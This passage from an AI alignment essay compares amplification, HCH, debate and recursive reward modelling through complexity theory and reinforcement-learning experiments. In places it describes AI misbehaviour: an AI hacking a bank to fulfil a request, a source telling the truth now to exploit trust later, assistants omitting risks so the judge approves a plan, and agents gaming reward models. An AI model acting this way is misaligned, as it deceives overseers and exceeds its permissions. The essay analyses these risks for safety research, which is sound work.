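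Dai also argued that an overseer who understands everything a model does throughout training is in effect programming it by hand, and by a clumsy method, since most training adjusts a model through many small changes. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know which facts the model has learned, which requires less than fully understanding how it works. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The result probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, but running the regression is far easier than choosing the line by hand.

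Christiano also pointed out that a tree may use an intuition just because it works. If mathematicians keep proving Ramanujan's claims, the tree can infer that his intuition produces true statements, and trust the next one. However, the proofs fit equally well with an intuition that is right only where somebody can check it, so no number of them changes the odds between the two explanations. Christiano relied on general reliability being more likely from the start. Dai worried that the alternative could keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that has to rely on such judgements many times.

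Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He thought errors in uncheckable cases would be catastrophic only if the source of the statements had its own aims and was telling the truth for now to exploit people's trust later. Ruling that out with a tree would require knowing what was going on inside the source, which brings back the work of understanding it.

A commenter replying to Dai suggested a weaker option for one use Christiano had in mind, in which a tree inspects its own computations for anything harmful. The tree could treat every computation it fails to understand within kN steps as a problem, and use only the rest. The commenter did not think Christiano was arguing for this. It would be safer than trusting opaque reasoning, but the tree would lose every idea it could get only from a method that takes too many steps to understand. It might still prove a particular theorem another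 way, but it could not use the rejected method to decide which theorems were worth trying to prove. And if the number of steps needed for understanding does grow faster than N, the tree would have to reject more and more of what the most powerful models do.

### Skills that nobody can put into words

A tree can also lose skills that its own members have. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Dai. A translator who has learnt from a great many sentences may be able to use that knowledge only when translating a whole sentence. If each copy of the translator sees just a few words, none of them can apply the skill. Christiano proposed dividing the task anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds, he wrote, the system might not know any French and could only suggest looking things up in a dictionary.

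In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) argues that translation is only one of many such skills. Dai compares the knowledge behind them to a neural network's weights, which produce good answers only for the kind of input the network was trained on. Understanding a request and judging what the person making it would want may both depend on such knowledge. People with a shallow grasp of a language often miss ambiguities, and a tree working on small pieces would tend to take instructions too literally for the same reason. In the discussion below the post, Dai imagines a user who asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks a bank because it doesn't know that the user would consider this wrong.

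Dai had two objections to Christiano's hope that outside sources, such as human experts, could make up for lost skills. First, if the people in the tree only carry out literal-minded steps, it is unclear why anyone should use a tree instead of training a model directly on the outside sources. Second, learning from an outside expert involves the same choice as before. Long exchanges risk corrupting the expert, for example with a manipulative argument, while short ones miss knowledge the expert cannot put into words.

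In reply, Christiano agreed that people limited to small inputs could not reliably detect ambiguities at first, but hoped they would improve as amplification continued. He also saw a use for a tree that only followed an explicit method, because the method might be correct but far too slow to run, and amplification could train a fast model to approximate it.

A developer could avoid the loss in translation by letting each person read whole sentences, though this would weaken protection against harmful messages. It would also preserve only skills that the person already has. A tree of copies of Ramanujan would keep his intuition as long as each copy saw enough of a problem to use it, but letting copies of someone else read more would not give them that intuition.

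### Searching for the missing explanation

If an expert cannot explain a skill, a computer might be able to search for an explanation that works. Christiano proposed a method for this called "learning the prior". Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. The people labelling the photographs don't know the breeds. They have a correctly labelled set, in which every husky is on snow, and a new unlabelled set, in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the labelled set might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports Christiano's diagnosis that neural networks have the wrong prior, meaning that they differ from people in what they treat as likely before seeing any data.

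The method doesn't rely on the network's own guess about what the labels mean. It searches for written instructions z that make the following score as high as possible:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the instructions would give photograph x its correct label y, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photograph with a white lower half" fit the labelled set equally well, so the sum is the same for both. People find the first description far more plausible, so it scores higher. They then use it to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

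This works without anyone having to explain their own skill, so it responds directly to Zhu's problem. In Ramanujan's case, researchers could search for written rules of thumb that help ordinary mathematicians predict which identities are true, even if Ramanujan could never have stated those rules.

There may be no suitable rules in a form people can use. According to Barnes, the biggest problem with written instructions is that language may be unable to convey some kinds of knowledge at a reasonable length. Even for recognizing dogs, a list of features may work less well than the unconscious pattern recognition of someone who has seen many examples, and it is much less clear what instructions would help a person understand how proteins fold. Searching for good instructions among long texts is also hard, because we can't improve a text through small numerical adjustments as we can a neural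 network.

Amplification could help with the length of the instructions. Christiano imagined instructions that filled a library, or ran to trillions of words, with different copies consulting different parts. But he accepted that the basic version would not match a person who had spent years practising on the data, which is how people usually acquire intuition. He later wrote that, to be competitive, the instructions would have to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network.

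Barnes therefore considers using a neural network with notes that describe what its parts detect. A blind person could label photographs this way by running the network and reading that it had found pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat. The notes could be wrong, since calling a snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the labelled photographs perfectly. A person might catch the mistake by noticing that ears and fur have no effect on the supposed husky detector. Barnes leaves open what kind of notes would let people use everything a network has learned, and calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

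### Finding and checking

How much Zhu's challenge matters depends on what the tree is given. Christiano distinguishes an idealised case, in which the overseer is told only how complex C is, from a practical one, in which it can use C itself as a hint. In the idealised case, the tree would have to match a Ramanujan-like prover without seeing it. It would therefore have to find the results itself, and none of the arguments above shows that it could. In the practical case, the prover supplies the results and the tree has to judge them.

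A result is much easier to judge if it comes with a proof. Copies can check separate lines, and the work depends on the proof's length rather than on how hard it was to find. But Zhu's evidence that explicit steps are enough for checking comes from results that often came without proofs. Mathematicians studied Ramanujan's notebooks for decades, and as late as 2011 and 2012 they were finding that brief remarks in his writings were deep results in number theory that nobody had suspected. To check a claim that has no proof, somebody has to find one, which may take as much insight as the claim itself did. So a tree that judges a model's ideas can probably go further than a tree that has to produce them, but mainly where the model can also give reasons that people can check.

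## What do the complexity proofs show about each scheme's reach?

Computer scientists have a theory of how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. They sort problems into complexity classes by how fast the time or memory required grows with n, the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if n appears in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. For an input of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

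In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger uses these classes to compare idealised training schemes. He took the method from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who had applied it to debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Hubinger replaces the human with an idealised H, who can solve exactly the problems that take polynomial time. H can consult the model during training, and there is no limit on what the model can compute. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers. A model is optimal if no further training could improve its score.

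H trusts these answers without needing to be able to check them, because H knows that the model is optimal. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Irving and colleagues noted that if we count only what H can verify, debate reaches NP rather than PSPACE.

The table describes each class of yes-or-no problems and gives Hubinger's results as he corrected them in July 2020. Each class contains all those above it.

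| Class | Problems in the class | Schemes that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time | Plain imitation of H |
| NP | A program can check a proof of any "yes" in polynomial time | |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | A program can solve them in exponential time | Weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
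| NEXP | A program can check a proof of any "yes" in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination, in which one side can question an earlier copy of the other |
| R | A program can solve them, with no limit on time or memory | Strong HCH |

Leike and colleagues showed that recursive reward modelling reaches NP. Hubinger raised that to PSPACE and placed weak HCH and approval-based amplification there too. A reader then sketched a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP. Hubinger was already preparing a similar proof, and he moved all three schemes up to EXP. Each result is a lower bound, so a scheme may reach a higher class than the table lists.

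### A long calculation from short questions

In the proofs for HCH, the people in the tree simulate a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state. At each step, fixed rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Turing machines can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so if a tree can simulate every machine that stops within exponential time, it can solve every problem in EXP.

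In Hubinger's first proof, each person receives the whole tape, carries out one step and passes the new tape down the tree. People in weak HCH can exchange only short messages, so the tape must be short, which limits this method to PSPACE. In the EXP proof, each person asks about the previous step in questions that mention only a step number and a cell, and nobody sees the tape.

For example, take a machine with two cells that both contain 0. It starts in state A with its head on cell 1, and has three rules:

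- In state A, on a 0, write 1, move right and switch to state B.
- In state B, on a 0, leave it alone, move left and stay in state B.
- In state B, on a 1, stop and answer "yes".

The machine writes a 1 in cell 1, reads cell 2, returns to cell 1 and outputs "yes" at the third step. A tree can find this answer as follows.

1. The person at the top, who knows that the machine stops within three steps, asks a copy for the outcome of step 3.
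2. That copy asks for the machine's state and the position of its head after step 2, and hears "state B, cell 1". The copy then asks what cell 1 contained after step 2, hears "1", and applies the third rule to get "yes".
3. The copy who has to say what cell 1 contained after step 2 first asks where the head was after step 1. It was on cell 2, so step 2 can't have changed cell 1. The copy therefore asks what cell 1 contained after step 1.
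4. The copy who receives that question asks about the start, and hears that the machine was in state A with its head on cell 1, which contained a 0. By the first rule, the machine wrote a 1 there, so the answer is "1".

Other copies work out the state and head position after each step in the same way. Everyone knows the starting arrangement, so nobody needs help with questions about it. Every other question about the machine leads to two questions about the previous step, so the whole tree has 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 people. None of them has to understand what the machine is for, so this is the blind rule-following that Yudkowsky objected to.

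The same strategy works for a machine that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That number has only 31 digits, so a person can ask about any step in a single line of text. The answers are also reliable if the model is optimal. It must answer questions about the start correctly, and if it is right about one step, it is right about the next because H applies the rules. Every chain of questions ends at the start, so the strange solutions to HCH's defining equation that cousin_it described can't arise here.

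Strong HCH can use the simpler strategy of passing the tape along. Each person receives pointers to the tape on either side of the head instead of copying it, so the tape can be any length. The tree can therefore simulate any Turing machine that eventually halts, which is why strong HCH accesses R.

### The same class for copying and for judging

Hubinger's proofs for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reuse the strategy for weak HCH. H rates each answer by how close it comes to H's own, so getting the highest rating means giving the answer H would give. For recursive reward modelling, Hubinger considers only single-action tasks and assumes a perfect reward model.

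The proof makes recursive reward modelling behave like weak HCH, which shows that it can do at least as much as weak HCH. The proof never uses the feature that was supposed to take recursive reward modelling further, the model's ability to propose something H would not have written. These lower bounds therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that recursive reward modelling has the greater reach.

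A more recent theorem nearly rules it out for unlimited budgets. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study language models that can hand a subtask to a fresh copy of themselves and get back only the answer. They prove that if each call works with a polynomial amount of text, and any tools it uses stay within exponential time and polynomial memory, no system built from these nested calls can solve a problem outside EXP, however elaborate the program that controls it.

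The theorem applies to weak HCH, which it doesn't mention, and to recursive reward modelling on single-answer tasks, provided that every chain of questions ends and every message stays below a fixed polynomial length. A program can imitate a perfect optimiser by trying every possible short answer, since there are only exponentially many. Together with Hubinger's lower bounds, this means both schemes reach exactly EXP under these conditions. Letting models propose ideas then adds nothing to what either scheme could eventually solve, so any advantage has to appear at finite budgets.

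### Levels and rounds of training

The EXP proof needs a tree with about as many levels as the machine has steps. If M matches a tree with k levels, Amp(M) matches one with k + 1, so a perfect round of training adds one level. A developer who finished a round every day for ten years would have about 3,650 levels, enough to simulate about as many steps of a Turing machine. An ordinary laptop does that much in a few millionths of a second. A problem that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need about 10³⁰ rounds. A trained model might generalise correctly to much deeper questions, but then we would be relying on that instead of the proof.

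Many hard problems don't need so many levels. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. A person in the tree can pick one variable, ask one copy to try "true" and ask another to try "false". For a formula with 30 variables, this takes 31 levels and about 2.1 billion people. More generally, trees with a polynomial number of levels can solve every problem in PSPACE. They can't solve the hardest problems in EXP unless PSPACE and EXP turn out to be the same class, which few theorists expect.

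Yang and colleagues find a similar pattern in language models. Suppose a model's context, the text it can see at once, grows polynomially with the length of the problem. A model that makes no calls to itself can solve only problems in P. With a fixed depth of calls it can solve everything in PSPACE, and with unlimited depth everything in EXP. Their proof for unlimited depth resembles the one for weak HCH, since each call tracks one step number and one position on the tape. The depth required may again be exponential.

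The middle result doesn't carry over to HCH. In the model Yang and colleagues describe, a caller can throw away its notes and continue from the answer it receives, so it can keep working indefinitely. Each person in HCH has limited time and can ask only a limited number of questions, so a tree with a fixed number of levels has only polynomially many people and can't solve anything outside P.

Yang and colleagues also point out that repeated calls can greatly increase the total work, and that storing answers for reuse would reduce it. The 16 people in the toy tree answer only 10 different questions between them. For a machine that takes 100 steps, the tree would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ people but only around ten thousand different questions. A scheme that can look up earlier answers therefore has a far greater reach for the same amount of work.

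Yang and colleagues tested recursive calls on two tasks. For one, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve SAT puzzles by backtracking, with each new call trying a value for one more variable. It got 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones right. On hard puzzles, which were left out of its training, it got 64%, while much larger models without this training scored between 46% and 53%. Guessing would give 50%.

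For the second task, they trained small models to reproduce an exact solver's search through positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% in full, compared with 1% for a model that wrote out its reasoning in one sequence and 5.6% for one that could also erase and summarise its notes. In both tasks, people chose how to divide the work into subtasks, and the models learned to follow that division. The results are good evidence that calls help a model carry out a division it has been taught, but they don't show that a model or a person could find a suitable division for an open-ended problem. The recursive model also made at least one error in most of the longer searches, whereas the complexity proofs hold only if every answer is right.

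### Proposals and replies

Leike and colleagues offer a different comparison, which does use the model's freedom to propose. They compare plain reward modelling to a logical statement of the form

∃x. φ(x),

which means "there is an x for which φ(x) is true". The agent proposes x, and the user checks whether φ(x) holds. If x is short and the check takes polynomial time, this is NP. Their example is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there can be about 6 × 10¹⁶ such trips, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following its 20 links.

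Adding a level of recursion gives

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y),

or "there is an x such that φ(x, y) is true for every y". Suppose that x is the design of a bridge and y is a load. One agent proposes a design, and a second agent looks for a load that would make the bridge collapse. The user only has to check that one design under that one load. If the second agent is a perfect searcher and the bridge survives the worst load it can find, the bridge survives every load. With k levels, the scheme can handle statements with k alternating quantifiers, the "there is" and "for every" parts. Leike and colleagues add that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, which suggests that the scheme covers a very broad range of tasks.

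With a single level of recursive reward modelling, an ideal agent can already solve problems in NP, while weak HCH with any fixed number of levels stays in P. So if P and NP are different, letting the model propose answers helps a great deal when there are few rounds of training. But this assumes that training produces a perfect searcher. The tree for the 30-variable formula does the same search explicitly, with more levels and a huge number of people. In recursive reward modelling, the search has to happen inside the model or during its training, and this comparison doesn't show that it will take little compute there.

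### Is checking really easier?

Leike and colleagues also use complexity theory to support their assumption that evaluating outcomes is often easier than producing good behaviour. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but that no program can find in polynomial time.

This is weaker support than it may seem. Theorists put a problem in NP because its answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would mean that finding is sometimes hard when checking is easy, but it wouldn't show how many of the tasks people care about have an easy check. Nobody has a polynomial-time test for a good novel or a wise economic policy, for example. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that if the outcome is just "yes" or "no", judging it may be as hard as working it out. They think judging is easier again once the user asks for an explanation, because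 explanations are usually easier to check than to find. In the round-trip example, the trip itself explains a "yes". But we know of no short explanation that works for every "no", and somebody may have to rule out a vast number of trips.

Events in 2026 have also changed what we know about the gap between finding and checking. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on. It concerned 3-SAT, a form of SAT in which the formula consists of clauses with three variables each. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than 0, where n is now the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from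 a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP stays open. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

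The saving grows extremely slowly as formulas get larger. The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n for a formula with 65,536 variables, so the algorithm would be no faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. The exponent would not fall to half of n until the formula had 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method that practical SAT solvers use.

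The comparison that Leike and colleagues draw survives because it relies on P ≠ NP, not on the stronger hypothesis. The refutation does weaken one reason for believing P ≠ NP, which is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch lists his reasons, most of them written two years earlier, for believing several such conjectures. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two similar conjectures, he had little to go on except failed attempts and his own opinion, and AI systems had now refuted all three. For P ≠ NP, he also reasoned that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, which he finds hard to believe.

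Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. So the belief that Leike and colleagues relied on is nearly as strong as before. But we now have less reason to assume that the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is as wide as the best known algorithms suggest. If the gap is narrower, a model may find proposals more easily, but the user's assistants save less work by checking them instead of finding answers themselves.

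### Optimal models that nobody can build

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* used the results to argue against the schemes. According to the commenter, nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, at least for large inputs. The recursive schemes would solve such problems if trained to their optimum, so nobody can build the optimal models. Existing arguments that the schemes are safe concern those optimal models, so they provide no evidence about the systems developers would actually get.

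The commenter noted that this assumes PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved. Hubinger's corrected results for weak HCH and recursive reward modelling don't depend on that assumption, because EXP is provably larger than P. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum don't automatically apply to real models. He didn't think this counted against the schemes, and said that researchers would need to find guarantees that hold short of the optimum. He offered none in the discussion, so the objection still applies to any safety argument that depends on perfect training.

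Another commenter thought people should treat the proofs as analogies. The commenter compared them to proofs that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power. Such a proof would make the commenter trust an algorithm more, even though nobody has unlimited data. They found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because they didn't expect any of the schemes to work by simulating Turing machines. In the proof for debate, two sides narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can settle, which is also how people hope real debates will work. Hubinger agreed that the proofs are something like analogies for how powerful the schemes are in theory.

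Complexity classes also fit human abilities badly, because they describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, while people have fixed limits on time and memory. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, yet the same commenter could solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses. The commenter could not multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P.

A third commenter gave the example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem. It takes the same short time whatever the input, so its task is trivial by the standards of complexity theory, but somebody has to find the proof before anyone can write the program. General relativity and Hessian-free optimization are single discoveries of this kind, and placing a scheme in EXP doesn't establish whether it would make them with resources people could realistically provide.

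## What does recursive reward modelling gain by letting models propose?

To make a discovery with realistic resources, a scheme has to find the right idea and recognise it as good. In HCH, one of the people has to think of the idea, or they have to find it through a search they carry out step by step. In recursive reward modelling, an agent can also find it by trial and error during training, even if nobody would have suggested it. The complexity results suggest that this ability adds nothing to what the scheme could solve with unlimited resources. With limited resources, its value depends on how quickly training finds good ideas and how often the judge mistakes bad ideas for good ones.

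### Who works out what led to success

Finding a good strategy usually requires working out which earlier actions led to a later result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A Go player who has just won may not know which of more than a hundred moves mattered most. Leike and colleagues point out that a person who demonstrates a task, or rates each action in it, must already have largely solved this problem. A person who judges only the outcome can leave the problem to the agent, which makes many attempts and learns what the successful ones had in common.

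Imitation also misses thinking that doesn't show in what a person does, such as noticing an analogy with an unrelated field. Imitative amplification has people write out their steps, but this doesn't help with skills they can't put into words.

Leike and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of what they hope a search can find. AlphaGo played it in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. They describe it as a move that no human would have recommended, yet it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A system that only imitated human players would have been unlikely to choose it, but AlphaGo's training rewarded wins, however unusual the moves that led to them.

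Leike and colleagues bring up move 37 again when they discuss reward hacking, which covers both reward gaming and tampering with the process that computes the reward. They write that the problem is difficult because designers have to separate loopholes from creative solutions like move 37. In both cases, the agent earns a high reward for something its user did not expect. In Go, the result of the game shows which of the two has happened. An economic policy or a scientific theory has no such final score, so to decide whether a surprising proposal is brilliant or worthless, the judge has only the proposal and whatever the assistants can find out about it.

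### One step or a whole plan

The three limiting trees differ in how much of a good plan a human has to think of or understand in advance. Suppose the best way to settle a scientific question is to start by spending two years building an instrument that seems irrelevant. In HCH, a person has to think of building it. In the approval-maximising tree, a model can propose it, and Hubinger expects this tree to outperform HCH if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them. But the assisted judge has to approve building the instrument before it has shown any benefit. In the tree for recursive reward modelling, the judge can rate the finished research, so the agent can learn that the early work leads to better results.

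Leike and colleagues make a similar point about teaching an agent to do a backflip. A user who can't do a backflip can still teach the agent by rating each movement as the agent makes it. But then the user has to know which early movements lead to a backflip, which Leike and colleagues expect to limit the agent's ingenuity.

Learning from outcomes takes many complete attempts. That is practical in Go, where a computer can play thousands of games in a day, but not in research projects that take two years each. If the judge rates written plans instead, the agent learns faster, but the judge again has to approve a plan before seeing whether it works. So learning long-term strategies should help most in tasks that the agent can finish quickly or practise in a simulation.

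Hubinger also expects drawbacks. Models rewarded for approval may learn to produce ideas that sound convincing but are bad. People will quickly notice if such an idea fails as soon as somebody tries it, but if it takes years to fail, the scheme may look much better than it is.

Recursive reward modelling adds a problem because its tree contains many models trained to pursue long-term results. Hubinger warns that if each model values the final answer differently, they could "jockey for control of the tree". For example, if an assistant's training favours a plan, it might leave out some of the risks it was asked to list so that the judge accepts the plan. This would make the tree's answers worse as well as less safe. HCH has less of this problem because developers can choose the people in the tree and tell them how to work.

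### When good ideas are rare

Persuasive bad ideas do more harm when good ideas are rarer. In this made-up example, an assisted judge accepts 90% of good ideas and only 0.1% of bad ones. One in 100 of the ideas people propose is good, compared with one in a million of the much stranger ideas a machine proposes. The table shows what the judge accepts out of a billion proposals. The last row shows how accurate the judge would have to be for the machine's accepted ideas to be as reliable as the people's.

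| Who proposes | Good proposals | Bad ideas the judge accepts | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90% |
| Machine | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Machine | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

The judge is equally accurate in the first two rows. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted idea is good are the odds before judging multiplied by 0.9/0.001, or 900. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to a million become only about 1 to 1,100. For 90% of accepted ideas to be good again, the judge would have to accept bad ideas 10,000 times less often.

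A judge could come closer to this by combining several checks. If three checks each had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would pass 73% of good ideas and only one bad idea in a billion. More than 99% of the ideas the machine accepted would be good. But if all three checks miss the same flaw, the second and third add little.

So far, the example assumes that the machine's proposals are a random sample. Training against the judge makes the problem worse. The machine would need about 1,000 proposals on average to get one accepted, that one would almost certainly be bad, and training would then make similar ideas more common. The judge's 0.1% error rate was an average over the bad ideas the machine produced at the start. As the machine learns to propose mostly the kinds of bad idea the judge accepts, the error rate on its new proposals could rise towards 100%.

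Leike and colleagues give an example from Atari games, in which researchers trained a reward model on human feedback, stopped updating it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. People who keep giving feedback during training can correct such errors, but only if they notice them. A new kind of idea also tends to lie outside the reward model's training data, and Leike and colleagues know of no principled way to make the model's predictions reliable there.

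A better proposer would help as much as a better judge. If 1 in 10,000 of the model's ideas were good, instead of 1 in a million, the judge could wrongly accept bad ideas at about a hundred times the rate and the ideas it accepted would be just as reliable. A model that has learned from human work starts out proposing fewer absurd ideas. But the closer it stays to human work, the less likely it is to come up with something like move 37. How much recursive reward modelling gains therefore depends on whether trial and error can take a model beyond what it learned by imitation.

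### Does trial and error go beyond imitation?

Developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a base model already trained to imitate a large amount of human text. Researchers have studied what reinforcement learning adds mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. The reward then contains few errors of judgement, so these experiments test what a model can learn to propose, separately from whether people could judge it.

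Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 roughly shows which problems it can solve at all with a realistic number of attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from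 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The six training algorithms tested gave similar results.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more reliably without adding new ones.

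However, a model that had learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved problems that its base model could not. This is encouraging for imitative amplification, which also trains a model to imitate something stronger than itself. Imitation can therefore help a model solve more problems, but only those that its source can solve.

The training method helps explain why the range can shrink. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if 0.2% of a model's answers to a hard problem are correct, 98.4% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. All eight answers then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare correct answer can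 disappear, even though the model had about a 40% chance before training of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

A few worked examples can get training past this obstacle. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then looked for problems that the model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, trained it on a teacher's solutions to twenty of them, and returned to reinforcement learning. After they repeated this procedure three times, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models. The missing ideas came from the teacher, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning would have found them alone. In a recursive scheme, a human with AI assistants might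 be able to act as the teacher, but only for ideas that they can work out together.

### Evidence that training can build something new

Several replies to Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can go further with more time or more suitable tasks. One of them, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), describes programming tasks on which models made little progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. It treats the jump as evidence that the models had discovered new procedures. A jump could also occur when a solution the model already produced very rarely becomes common enough for training to reinforce it.

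Another reply, ProRL (2025), argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) cite that work in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and add an experiment in which they controlled everything the base model had learned. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. A length limit made the harder problems impossible to solve by applying one rule at a time.

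On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems on both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into a single step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". The base model's training data contained no such steps. The reinforcement learning didn't include the two hardest levels either, so the model must have learned these shortcuts on easier problems and carried them over.

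Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation by training another copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, while the model trained with reinforcement learning kept improving. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that happened not to spoil the result, and imitation trains the model to repeat that step. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

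Results were similar for Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logical circuits. The starting model rarely solved problems on the four harder levels, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems on each of those levels, with 16 attempts per problem. It also learned a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that no training problem had required.

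This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its practical range. But the model learned a new combination of familiar steps, and it needed suitable material to combine. When Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the letter-rewriting model fewer examples of several reductions in a row, it never learned to use the shortcuts reliably. The experiment doesn't show that training could produce a concept when the base model has no such material to combine.

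### What pass@k can miss

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained and base models scored about the same, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

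They then combined the two models, letting the base model write most of each answer. The trained model chose the next word or piece of a word only where the two disagreed about the most likely one, which was about 4% of the time. The combination recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices that its own pass@256 score did not reflect, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model.

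*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which resembles, on a small scale, what people hope for from AlphaGo's move 37. But it also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, even though the reward was exact. For the larger models, pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat.

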